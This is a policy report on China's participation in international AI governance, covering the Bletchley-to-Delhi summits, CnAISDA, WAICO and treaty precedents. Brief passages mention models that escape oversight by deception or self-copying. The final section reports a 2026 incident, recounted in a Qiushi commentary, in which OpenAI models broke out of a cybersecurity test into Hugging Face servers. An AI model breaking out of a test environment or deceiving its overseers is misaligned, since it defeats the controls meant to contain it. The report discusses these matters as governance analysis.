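The British government invited China to the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, despite considerable controversy, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. They resolved to study the dangers together and to write their own national policies, which could differ with each country's circumstances. The declaration says developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and gives testing as one way to meet it, but it doesn't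 require companies to show a government anything. This is softer than the account in *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, which says the declaration called on developers to submit frontier models for safety testing.

In Seoul six months later, the hosts invited China to the ministers' meeting but not to the leaders' session the day before. China attended but did not join the resulting agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). That agreement, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), set out plans by 27 countries and the EU to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. Their examples were models that could help terrorists and other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models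 that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. The ministers hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit.

Of the four summit texts, this statement is the most specific about dangerous capabilities and the only one China stayed out of. China's reasons are unclear. Part of the statement covered cooperation between national safety institutes, and China had no such institute in May 2024, but Rwanda and Nigeria had none either and still signed. One Chinese company, Zhipu, signed a separate pledge for developers at the same summit, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed it later. That pledge was stricter than anything the governments agreed to, because companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below a limit they had defined. In early 2026, *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, from the American research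 institute IAPS, found that several signatories had yet to publish the safety frameworks they had promised.

China sent a more senior delegation to the Paris summit in February 2025. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing led it as Xi's special envoy, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. China signed the closing statement, while the United States and Britain declined, DW (2025) reported. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit about excessive regulation, but the statement contained no regulations, only general aims such as AI that is open, inclusive, safe and sustainable. China gave up nothing by signing, and this time it looked more cooperative than the United States.

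China and the United States both endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later, along with 88 other countries. In the text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, the word "voluntary" appears ten times, and IAPS points out that frontier AI does not appear. A vice minister led China's delegation, which was smaller than in Paris, and TIME described China as "all but absent". The summit fell in the week of Chinese New Year, and India is a strategic rival, so the low turnout isn't good evidence that Beijing had lost interest in AI diplomacy. The American delegation rejected global governance of AI outright.

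China and the United States have each signed three of the four summit declarations. Both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but the New Delhi one no longer included the earlier language about catastrophic harm.

### The safety-institute network and China's counterpart

At the leaders' session in Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on the science of AI safety. Their agreement, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), led to an international network of safety institutes. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

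The UK AI Security Institute (2026) lists ten members of the network: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya was a founding member even though it had not signed the Seoul statement, so signing was not a condition of entry. Admitting China would be much harder, because the other members would have to decide how much to tell it about testing for cyber and biological capabilities.

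China's candidate for a seat is CnAISDA, the safety association that Fu Ying presented in Paris. It is a coalition of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) and research groups under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues examined it four months after the launch and found no sign of a separate staff, research team or budget. The British institute, by comparison, had over 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's address and telephone number were at Tsinghua, and its website was only in English.

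CnAISDA's coalition structure isn't unusual, since Canada, France and India also built their safety institutes out of existing organisations. But it fits uneasily alongside them because its main job is to represent China abroad. Three of its members (BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and an academy under the industry ministry) do test models, sometimes for dangers such as advice on making chemical weapons, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of the tests hard to judge. The association itself does no testing, and it has no visible power to make a Chinese developer hand over a model. If it signed an agreement on joint testing, its foreign partners would still need to find out which ministry, if any, backed it. Fu Ying has said that the government supported the association's creation, but the exact relationship between the two is unclear.

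Another obstacle is that BAAI is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it, so an American institute might hesitate to work with a coalition that includes BAAI. Singapore has still worked with BAAI on red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses.

CnAISDA's founding document goes further than the organisation itself, proposing to give the international community the means to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version says "distribution" (*fenfa*) instead of "proliferation", which on a plain reading would cover publishing weights. Yet in her article on the launch, Fu defended open-source models, arguing that their openness makes problems easier to find. On catastrophic risk, the English version proposes "early warning thresholds", while the Chinese version proposes early warning without mentioning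 thresholds. In the organisation's name, "safety" comes before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

### The United Nations, APEC and the Paris Call

China prefers to discuss AI at the UN, where it has supported nearly every AI proposal. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on capacity building, which the United States co-sponsored. Both passed without a vote, and neither covers military uses. The UN suits Beijing because developing countries have a large majority in the General Assembly, which can only make recommendations, and China has a veto in the Security Council, which can impose obligations.

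The Assembly also created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue. The panel is supposed to give governments an unbiased account of how AI is affecting economies and societies, according to the Secretary-General in Gokmen's *UN chief urges countries to push for joint AI rules without delay* (2026). Under its mandate, the panel must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. The United States still opposed it, and voted against the panel's members in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 with China in favour.

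At the first Dialogue, in July 2026, Guterres called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, according to Africanews' *UN Secretary-General calls for AI regulation* (2026). That week, a Chinese diplomat welcomed a new UN network of training centres, whose founding members include Fudan University's AI governance centre. In the remarks reported by Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026), the diplomat talked about talent, technology and the needs of developing countries. China is enthusiastic about the UN, but so far this has required it to give up very little.

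China hosted the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026, which gave it a chance to set the agenda. Many people expected AI regulation to be a main theme. ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports that the leaders only praised APEC's efforts to "advance discussions", and calls AI regulation a major point of contention between China and the United States. The leaders also endorsed a separate statement on new technologies and employment. Everything APEC does is voluntary and needs consensus, according to City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026).

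Washington may have watered the text down, but China hadn't asked for much. The Egyptian outlet Sada Elbalad (2026) reported that China had proposed a statement to senior officials that week on how AI and the digital economy could improve people's lives, with some attention to unsafe development. Foreign Minister Wang Yi still called the overall outcome the most consequential in APEC's history (The Standard, *Chinese Foreign Minister hails 'Shenzhen Outlook' as milestone as APEC summit concludes*, 2026).

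The Paris Call, ten days earlier, went further on safety. Its signatories agreed to build a common framework for testing advanced models for risks involving cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and to publish non-sensitive results in a public repository. They also agreed to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents. Developers promised to let qualified outsiders evaluate their systems and to set up ways to interrupt those systems, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). A developer that has published a model's weights can interrupt only the copies on its own machines. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French communiqué gave no timetable or penalties.

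Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Call, but China did not. This is only weak evidence that China rejects such commitments, because the French presidency's list of governments at the meeting doesn't include China, and it isn't clear whether anyone invited Beijing. The United States didn't sign either, although its Treasury secretary attended. The Call remains open to new signatories, so China could still join.

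Two newer plans will test China more directly. Guterres wants a framework for AI risks within a year and said it should be "globally inclusive", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to the Prime Minister's Office.

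China belongs to the G20, so this time it will take part in the drafting. It will probably accept Burnham's demand that humans always keep control of AI, which is close to what Xi said in Shanghai. The independent checks are less certain, because the G20 works by consensus and either Beijing or Washington could have them removed.

### How China has behaved in older treaties

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, began work in 1957, and the People's Republic joined in 1984. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and China, which had long attacked it as discriminatory, joined in 1992. The delays had several causes, one of which was that the government in Taiwan held China's seat at the UN until 1971.

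China accepted nuclear inspections on lenient terms. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear-weapon states and requires comprehensive inspections only of its other members. Under a voluntary agreement from the late 1980s, China gives the IAEA a list of only civilian facilities, and the agency chooses which of them to inspect. In 2002 China became the first of the five to bring into force an additional protocol, which requires it to report more to the agency, mainly about its nuclear dealings with countries without nuclear weapons.

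China's conduct since joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been mixed. In the mid-1990s, a Chinese state company sold Pakistan ring magnets for enriching uranium at a plant the IAEA did not inspect. Under American pressure, Beijing promised in 1996 to stop helping such facilities, and it later wrote proper export controls. More recently, it stopped sending the IAEA its annual figures for civilian plutonium. Those reports were voluntary, so China broke no rule, but most AI proposals also rely on voluntary reporting.

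The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer match for AI because its inspectors visit ordinary commercial plants. China took part in the negotiations, ratified the convention in 1997 before it took effect, and has accepted routine inspections of its chemical industry ever since. So Beijing doesn't object in principle to foreign inspectors in Chinese companies. The convention also lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory. No country has used that right, so nobody knows how China would respond.

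China held out for better terms before joining the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, in 1991. By then the members had set up a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. Those countries also had ten extra years to comply. China officially stopped making the main ozone-destroying gases, known as CFCs, in 2007, ahead of its deadline. In 2018, scientists noticed that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, were rising again. A team led by Matthew Rigby used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell. The central government appears to have signed in good faith, but it missed or tolerated cheating by factories until outsiders produced evidence.

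China negotiated for 15 years to enter the World Trade Organization (WTO) and joined in 2001 on stricter terms than most members had faced. Membership meant accepting rulings by outside judges, and China has usually changed the measures it lost cases over. It dropped its export quotas on rare earths, for instance, after losing a case in 2014. But it can be very slow to comply. A WTO panel ruled against its restrictions on foreign card-payment companies in 2012, and the first American network began processing domestic payments there only in 2020. The United States, for its part, blocked the appointment of new appeal judges until the appeals body stopped working in 2019, and China then joined a substitute system.

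The clearest refusal concerns the South China Sea. China had ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which makes arbitration compulsory but lets members exclude some kinds of dispute. When the Philippines brought a case in 2013, China said the tribunal had no jurisdiction and refused to take part. In 2016 the tribunal ruled that China's claim to historic rights across most of the sea had no legal basis. The ruling is binding under the convention, but China called it null and void and carried on as before.

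Other great powers have done the same. The United States withdrew from a case Nicaragua brought against it at the International Court of Justice, rejected the 1986 judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. It has never ratified the law of the sea convention. Refusing to let foreign judges decide questions of security is probably characteristic of powerful states in general rather than of China in particular.

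### What to expect of a body with inspectors

China has tended to join international agreements once membership offered something it wanted, and then to keep most of the terms, with some evasion and delay. On that record, it would probably join an AI body that pools science or compares test methods, provided it got a full seat. It might also let inspectors into a list of declared data centres if the United States opened its own on the same terms and military sites were excluded. It would be much less likely to accept searches anywhere in the country, or a tribunal whose rulings on whether it had cheated were final.

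A cap on AI training would be harder for China to accept than IAEA inspections, which limit almost nothing because the treaty lets China keep its weapons. The cap would restrict a technology in which China is still trying to catch up, so arms control is a better precedent. In 2019 and 2020 the United States pressed China to join nuclear talks with Russia, and Beijing refused on the ground that its arsenal was far smaller. The argument that a country that is behind might welcome a high cap therefore did not hold for warheads. China's position may be changing, though it is still far from accepting a limit. Xi, Trump and Vladimir Putin discussed reducing nuclear arsenals when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026, according to ABC Color.

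The analogy with the ozone agreement is also weak because AI violations would be harder to detect. Scientists could detect the illegal CFC-11 from outside China because the gas drifted to them. Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium to see whether any is missing. Satellite images can show large data centres but not what they are computing, and someone can copy a model's weights without anything going missing. An AI agreement would therefore need more cooperation from the inspected country than the ozone agreement did, and China's record is weakest where compliance depends on its own reporting.

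The sample is also tiny, and most of it dates from when China was poorer and was joining organisations that other countries had designed. China can now found its own, as it did with WAICO, so it has less reason to accept other countries' entry terms. Who writes the rules therefore matters more. China helped negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has the most intrusive inspections it has accepted.

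Singer and colleagues think formal membership may be the wrong focus. After the Seoul summit, a Chinese industry alliance wrote its own version of the companies' safety pledge, and 17 firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed it. Ideas from abroad can evidently reach Chinese companies without a treaty. That is encouraging for shared standards, but it doesn't let outsiders check whether the companies keep their promises.

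## The World AI Cooperation Organization, the body China leads

WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation for civilian AI, based in Shanghai. China proposed it in 2025, and 38 states had signed its founding agreement by August 2026. Promoting safe AI is one of its official purposes, but nearly everything China has promised or planned for it so far is help for developing countries. The agreement would let members add safety work later but would not require them to do any.

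### From a 2023 initiative to a signed agreement

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that Xi announced in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. China (2025) later submitted the text to a UN commission on science and technology. In it, China asks countries to give development and *anquan* equal weight, build fair governance mechanisms through dialogue, and test AI systems according to their level of risk. It also objects to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI.

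Premier Li Qiang proposed a permanent organisation on 26 July 2025, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The conference released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day, which Geopolitechs published in English. Most of the points concern infrastructure, data, industry, energy and open-source software. The tenth, on safety, proposes risk assessments, systems for testing AI, sharing of threat information, and emergency response. The twelfth, on capacity building, includes mutual recognition of safety-testing platforms, so that one country would accept the results of another's test centre. Neither point assigns the work to an institution.

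Ma Zhaoxu, a Foreign Ministry official, said that the new organisation would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

Little happened in public for almost a year. Xi repeated the proposal at the APEC summit in South Korea that November, and in June 2026 the government was stepping up its preparations, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). No other country had formally announced that it would join. Then 29 states, including China, signed on 16 July. *China Plants The Flag*, from the newsletter AI Central, infers that much private diplomacy came first, which seems right. Eight more states signed on 30 and 31 July, according to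 Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), and by 12 August Foreign Minister Wang Yi put the total at 38.

### Who joined and who stayed out

China's Foreign Ministry counts 38 founding members, including those that signed after the ceremony. A list SESEC published on 7 August includes 37 of them.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
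|---|---|---|
| Asia, with Russia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa (north to south) | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, Congo (Brazzaville), Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
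| Europe and the Caucasus | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

No Western state is on the list, and no member of the G7 or the European Union has joined since. A Chinese science-exchange centre estimated that the 37 countries have nearly half of the world's population. The share is closer to 40 per cent according to UN figures, and China alone accounts for more than two-fifths of the group's population.

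Many developing countries are missing too. Anna Sytnik (2026), a Russian analyst who sits on a BRICS expert council, gives the fullest account of the membership in Kommersant's *Intellectual Majority*. Seven of the eleven members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, signed the agreement, but India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. The declaration BRICS leaders issued in Delhi in September welcomed the Shanghai conference but did not mention the organisation founded just before it. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation.

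India's absence damages WAICO the most, because India is the most populous country and itself wants to speak for the Global South. Sytnik thinks India might join if WAICO gave members real influence over decisions, and expects the question of India joining to come up when China chairs BRICS in 2027.

### What the founding agreement provides

Russia's Foreign Ministry published the agreement, and Sytnik worked from that text. Any state can join WAICO. It has two permanent organs, a council that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Each member has one vote in the council, which tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by a two-thirds majority. Members settle disputes by consultation, with no compulsory arbitration. They have to consider regional balance when choosing the council's chair and the secretariat's staff, but the agreement doesn't set a fixed rotation.

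China formally has no more power than Lesotho, but the host country of a new organisation can have a lot of influence over who prepares the decisions. The funding rules increase the risk of undue influence. Members pay annual contributions, and with the council's approval WAICO can also take voluntary money from governments, companies and individuals, and earn income from joint projects. Sytnik found no cap on any one donor's share, no compulsory public register of donations and no procedure for conflicts of interest. A Chinese AI company could in principle help fund the organisation that harmonises standards for its products.

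The safety provisions are general. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) gives the purpose as developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". SESEC also lists reducing risks and promoting trustworthy AI as aims. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open source among the organization's main functions. The RCC is a body of communications authorities from mainly post-Soviet countries, six of which are founders of the organization.

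None of these accounts mentions a duty to test models, report incidents or admit inspectors. Such a duty would be the most newsworthy clause in the agreement, so the agreement is very unlikely to contain one. Sytnik also notes that WAICO lacks a permanent, independent source of scientific advice, which is odd for an organisation that wants to coordinate technical standards. WAICO covers only civilian uses, so it has no say over military AI.

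Whether the agreement is in force is less clear. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, Beijing Daily reported, and the Foreign Ministry says China was the first country to do so. Russia's government accepted it by a decree that the broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November. The Russian business site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree and may have confused the two. Neither Sytnik nor SESEC reports how many ratifications the agreement needs.

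China does not appear to have published a budget, a scale of contributions, a work programme or the name of anyone who will run the secretariat. SESEC wrote in August that WAICO was still settling its leadership. On 9 November, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun still referred to the "preparatory process" and to getting the organisation running, according to Xinhua.

### What China promised and what has followed

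Xi made three pledges in Shanghai, according to Caixin Global's summary. China will provide 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. It will set up centres for applying AI with six regional blocs: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS. It will also supply 30 countries with MAZU, an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather.

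The training pledge of 1,000 places a year is small, at about seven for each of the 134 countries in the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. A few dozen well-chosen officials could still make a difference to a small country's regulator, but what they learn matters more than their number, and China has not said how much of the training will cover safety.

These are also China's own promises, and a country doesn't have to join WAICO to benefit from them. Egypt stayed out, but it belongs to the Arab League, the African Union and BRICS, so three of the planned centres would serve it. Membership may bring other advantages, since China's draft export controls of October would give members easier access to some Chinese technology.

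Two government documents from the same conference have a similar emphasis. The planning commission's (NDRC) AI Development Cooperation Action Plan includes a line about contributing "global public scientific goods" to the Global South. The Cyberspace Administration's initiative on the global governance of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, has a section on "respecting diverse governance models". Costigan, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, interprets both documents as open recruitment of countries outside the West.

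The second document is closer to the work of a safety body, because agents act across borders. Samm Sacks, who attended some of the smaller sessions in Shanghai, heard people discuss whether agents from different countries could work together, and under which technical standards. WAICO could take that up under its standards function. But China asks others to respect diverse models of governance, so it is probably not planning strict common rules.

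There is little sign of results yet. Guo's November statement did not mention any completed training, opened centre or new country using MAZU. Most of WAICO's known progress consists of signatures and ratifications, though four months is too short a time to judge a five-year programme. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reported in November that members had held a "first summit" in Beijing, where officials from Iran's Foreign Ministry and science vice-presidency proposed a department for AI ethics. One of them said that some other members liked the idea.

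### How WAICO compares with other AI bodies

A study from June 2026, a month before the signing, tried to measure what sets WAICO apart. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) used public documents to score WAICO and fourteen other AI institutions and agreements, although AI Central and the paper's conclusion both give the number of comparators as fifteen. Most of the researchers work at Tsinghua University.

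They gave each case 0, 0.5 or 1 for its emphasis on each of several principles, and combined five of these scores into an index:

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

They also scored how widely membership is open, from 0 for a small club to 1 for a universal body. A third score gave one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. Five of the fifteen cases show the range:

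| Institution or agreement | Orientation | Breadth of membership | Formal machinery |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | +2.0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| China's 2023 initiative | +1.5 | 1.00 | 1 |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | 0.0 | 1.00 | 3 |
| Network of safety institutes | −1.0 | 0.25 | 3 |
| EU AI Act | −2.0 | 0.33 | 5 |

Only WAICO and the 2023 initiative combine universal membership with a strong emphasis on sovereignty and development. None of the eight Western or like-minded cases makes development central. Guey and colleagues conclude that WAICO fills a gap, and that it will most likely be a place where developing countries agree on a position to take to other forums.

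The index can't show that WAICO neglects safety. An organisation with full marks for sovereignty, development, openness and safety, and none for rights, would score 3 − 1 = +2.0, the same as WAICO. The formula treats safety as the opposite of development, although readers would want to know whether the two really conflict.

The score of 1 for machinery is also out of date. WAICO now has a charter, voting rules, a defined membership and, at least on paper, a secretariat, which would raise the score to 4.

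Three predictions by Guey and colleagues have roughly held: the members are mostly developing countries, the agreement sets no political test for joining, and membership overlaps little with the Global Partnership on AI, which Western democracies founded in 2020 around shared values. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia belong to both. The predictions were not very risky, since China had already described whom it wanted to attract.

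### The precedent of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

Western governments have joined a China-led organisation before. Xi proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in 2013, and the United States urged its allies not to join. Britain decided to join anyway in March 2015, shortly before the deadline for founding members, and Germany, France and Italy followed within days. The bank opened in Beijing in January 2016 with 57 founding members, but the United States and Japan have never joined.

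China has about a quarter of the bank's votes, enough to block the biggest decisions, which need a three-quarters majority. China still accepted a good deal of outside influence. The bank adopted environmental and social rules similar to the World Bank's and financed many of its early projects jointly with established lenders. India became the bank's largest borrower despite its rivalry with China. But Canada froze its dealings with the bank in 2023, after the bank's Canadian head of communications resigned and alleged that Communist Party members dominated it, which the bank denied.

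WAICO's voting rules give newcomers more power than the bank's do. If the 38 signatories voted as a bloc, 20 new members could stop them from reaching two-thirds, assuming the rule counts all members. The EU has 27 member states, so European governments worried about Chinese control could join WAICO together and block proposals they disliked, though they could pass few of their own.

But they have less reason to join WAICO than they had to join the AIIB in 2015. The AIIB offered shares in a bank with $100 billion of capital, a say in rules still being negotiated, and possible contracts for their companies. WAICO's agreement is already signed, and the organization mainly offers access to AI for countries that lack it. European companies can download Chinese open-weight models without their governments joining WAICO.

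The bank is also a poor guide to what WAICO could do without the United States. A development bank can finance a power line in Bangladesh whether or not the United States is a shareholder. An AI safety body without the United States could pool research and help its members test models, but it could not set limits that covered the leading American developers.

### Could WAICO take on safety work?

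According to SESEC, the council can create subsidiary bodies and working groups whenever it sees a need, so WAICO could start work on safety without amending its agreement. It could do this through Iran's ethics department or, better, by taking up the Action Plan's point about recognising each other's test platforms. In Shanghai, Guterres similarly called for mutually recognised standards on model testing, risk identification and liability.

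WAICO's members also have a practical reason to want safety tests, because many of them are likely users of Chinese open-weight models. A ministry in Kenya or Indonesia that runs such a model on its own servers would benefit from knowing how the model behaved in tests and what went wrong for other users. Chinese developers would find it harder to refuse a joint request for this information from WAICO's members than separate requests from each.

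The evidence on the other side is stronger for now. According to SESEC, WAICO's three work priorities are capacity building, matching countries that need AI with those that supply it, and supporting the UN. Guo's statement in November also focused on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South. The Zhongjiao institute's idea that WAICO would respond jointly to deepfakes and cross-border attacks doesn't appear in the priorities or in Guo's statement.

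Independent testing would also be difficult because China has most of the members' expertise in testing frontier models and most of their frontier developers. Unless WAICO hired independent experts, Chinese testers would be checking Chinese models for Chinese customers. They could still find faults, but outsiders would have little reason to trust them if they reported none. Schaefer adds that China's earlier attempts to found technology-governance organisations were not particularly successful, though she considers this offer more attractive than most.

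WAICO is therefore best seen as a development organisation that also increases China's influence. Over several years it could plausibly take on a modest safety role, such as developing common test methods or keeping a shared list of incidents. It is much less likely to restrict the training or release of models, because China, which would be hurt most by such restrictions, is its founder, host and probably largest donor. If WAICO used independent testers, published results or adopted a rule that inconvenienced a Chinese company, there would be good reason to revise that judgement.

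### Whether China's leadership makes American participation harder

The United States launched its own coalition, Pax Silica, in late 2025 to work with allies and partners on AI supply chains. Its signatories include Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India. Ng and Chan (2026), in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world*, report that George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group described WAICO as China's answer to Pax Silica. The comparison is loose, since Pax Silica deals with supply chains and WAICO with cooperation on AI generally, but governments may still have to choose between them.

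Kazakhstan is a test case for whether a country can belong to both Pax Silica and WAICO. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026 and WAICO in July, and its president has offered to host a WAICO regional office. According to Sytnik, Washington drafted a warning that Pax Silica members could lose their place if they also join a competing Chinese system. The warning was still a draft when she wrote in September. WAICO's agreement does not forbid belonging to both.

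The United States is very unlikely to join WAICO. The founders include Russia, Iran, Cuba and Venezuela, and at the Beijing meeting one of Iran's representatives denounced American and Israeli use of AI in war. A president who wanted to join would have to defend sitting on a Chinese-hosted council with these governments, with one vote out of 39. Observer status would be easier, because the council can grant it to any non-member, but even that would require a large change in American policy.

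China's leadership of WAICO is less of an obstacle to a *separate* body that includes both China and the United States. Kenya belongs to WAICO and to the Western-led network of safety institutes, so a country can join both. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Four months later he asked for a global framework with independent oversight, so he evidently thinks one is still needed despite WAICO. If Beijing and Washington agreed on a set of tests, WAICO could help spread them to dozens of countries that neither the G7 nor the safety institutes reach.

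The risk is that Beijing comes to prefer an organisation that asks little of it. It could answer requests for inspections or independent tests by pointing to the cooperation it already leads. Americans who don't want a shared body could also cite WAICO as proof that China is building a rival bloc. So WAICO probably makes a joint body somewhat harder to set up, but more useful if the two governments manage it.

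## How far Beijing's concern about loss of control has become rules and practice

A government that feared losing control of AI would probably start with its own developers, because it can give them orders without anyone else's agreement. A domestic measure is good evidence of real concern if it burdens Chinese companies, by taking money or time or by stopping a product launch, and targets runaway behaviour or dangerous abilities. The second condition matters because Beijing would censor political content and guard its networks even if nobody worried about loss of control. If Beijing's stated concern were mainly positioning, it would make strong statements and impose rules that put little burden on companies. So far China has some measures that burden companies and some that target loss of control, but hardly any that do both.

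### What Xi meant by control

In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". Near the end of his speech, he added that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The first phrase is a stock formula, but the second was unusual for him. Sheehan finds it a striking way to end a speech that was largely a pitch to developing countries and foreign businesses. Just before it, Xi had quoted an old saying about wise people adapting to change, which Sheehan tentatively takes to mean that China will revise its plans if the technology changes enough.

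Xi's tone had been changing for months. Arcesati recalls in DigiChina's forum that Xi had already warned of loss of control at a Politburo study session in January, though he was speaking of future technologies in general. On 8 July he told China's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interprets this as a shift from thinking AI might go wrong to thinking it is going wrong. Lu says Chinese leaders used to mention safety at the end of their remarks on AI, or in a catch-all list with other topics.

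Outsiders disagree about what Xi meant by loss of control. MIRI quotes his remark as a warning that AI could escape human control, and ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* concludes that he has put technical AI safety at the top of the policy agenda. Sheehan and Arcesati are more cautious, because talk of control in China can also be about politics, cybersecurity, domestic technology or malfunctioning industrial systems.

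These meanings lead to different policies. A government that wants political control will check a chatbot's answers about the Communist Party, and one that wants domestic technology will buy Huawei's chips. Neither has much reason to find out whether a model can copy itself to another computer.

Arcesati sees Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks as one clue that he may worry about how models are designed. The clue is weak because Chinese regulators use "inherent" for poor training data as well as for flaws in models and algorithms. The word therefore also covers a chatbot that gives wrong answers because it learned from bad text.

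Xi's remark could have an effect even if he meant something narrow. Sheehan explains that Chinese officials and researchers cite the leader's words to win regulatory fights and large grants. Testing for loss of control is at an early stage in China, and the people working on it can now cite Xi's remark for the same purposes.

### Three essays from the party's theory journal

*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published Wen Ping's essay on human control, *Let Technology Forever Remain a Tool of Humans* (2026), the day before Xi's speech. Wen worries that people will stop judging for themselves and defer to algorithms, and that the public will be unable to understand or question the systems that decide who gets information, resources and opportunities. Wen blames Western instrumental rationalism for these dangers and looks for an answer in Marx, who saw machines as extensions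 of human powers, and in Confucius. Wen recommends ethics reviews and clear liability for companies. None of the dangers Wen describes involves an AI with goals of its own, so a government could adopt these recommendations without ever testing whether a model deceives its supervisors.

A week after the speech, the journal's website published a commentary that did describe such a danger. Zhong Yan, in *Who Takes the Blame for AI Possibly Losing Control?* (2026), recounts how OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test that July and got into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who leaves the hall and searches the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong presents both sides of the scientific debate, including Yann LeCun's view that people are projecting their own behaviour onto machines, but agrees with those who consider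 the risk real.

Zhong also cites the incident as proof that America's market-led approach pays too little attention to safety, and criticises Europe for holding back innovation with strict regulation. Zhong criticises no Chinese developer. This looks like positioning, but the technical argument is sound. Zhong argues that an AI system can do harm even if everything it writes is safe, because hundreds or thousands of small steps can add up to something its designers never imagined. This is awkward for China because its own mandatory tests mostly check what a model writes.

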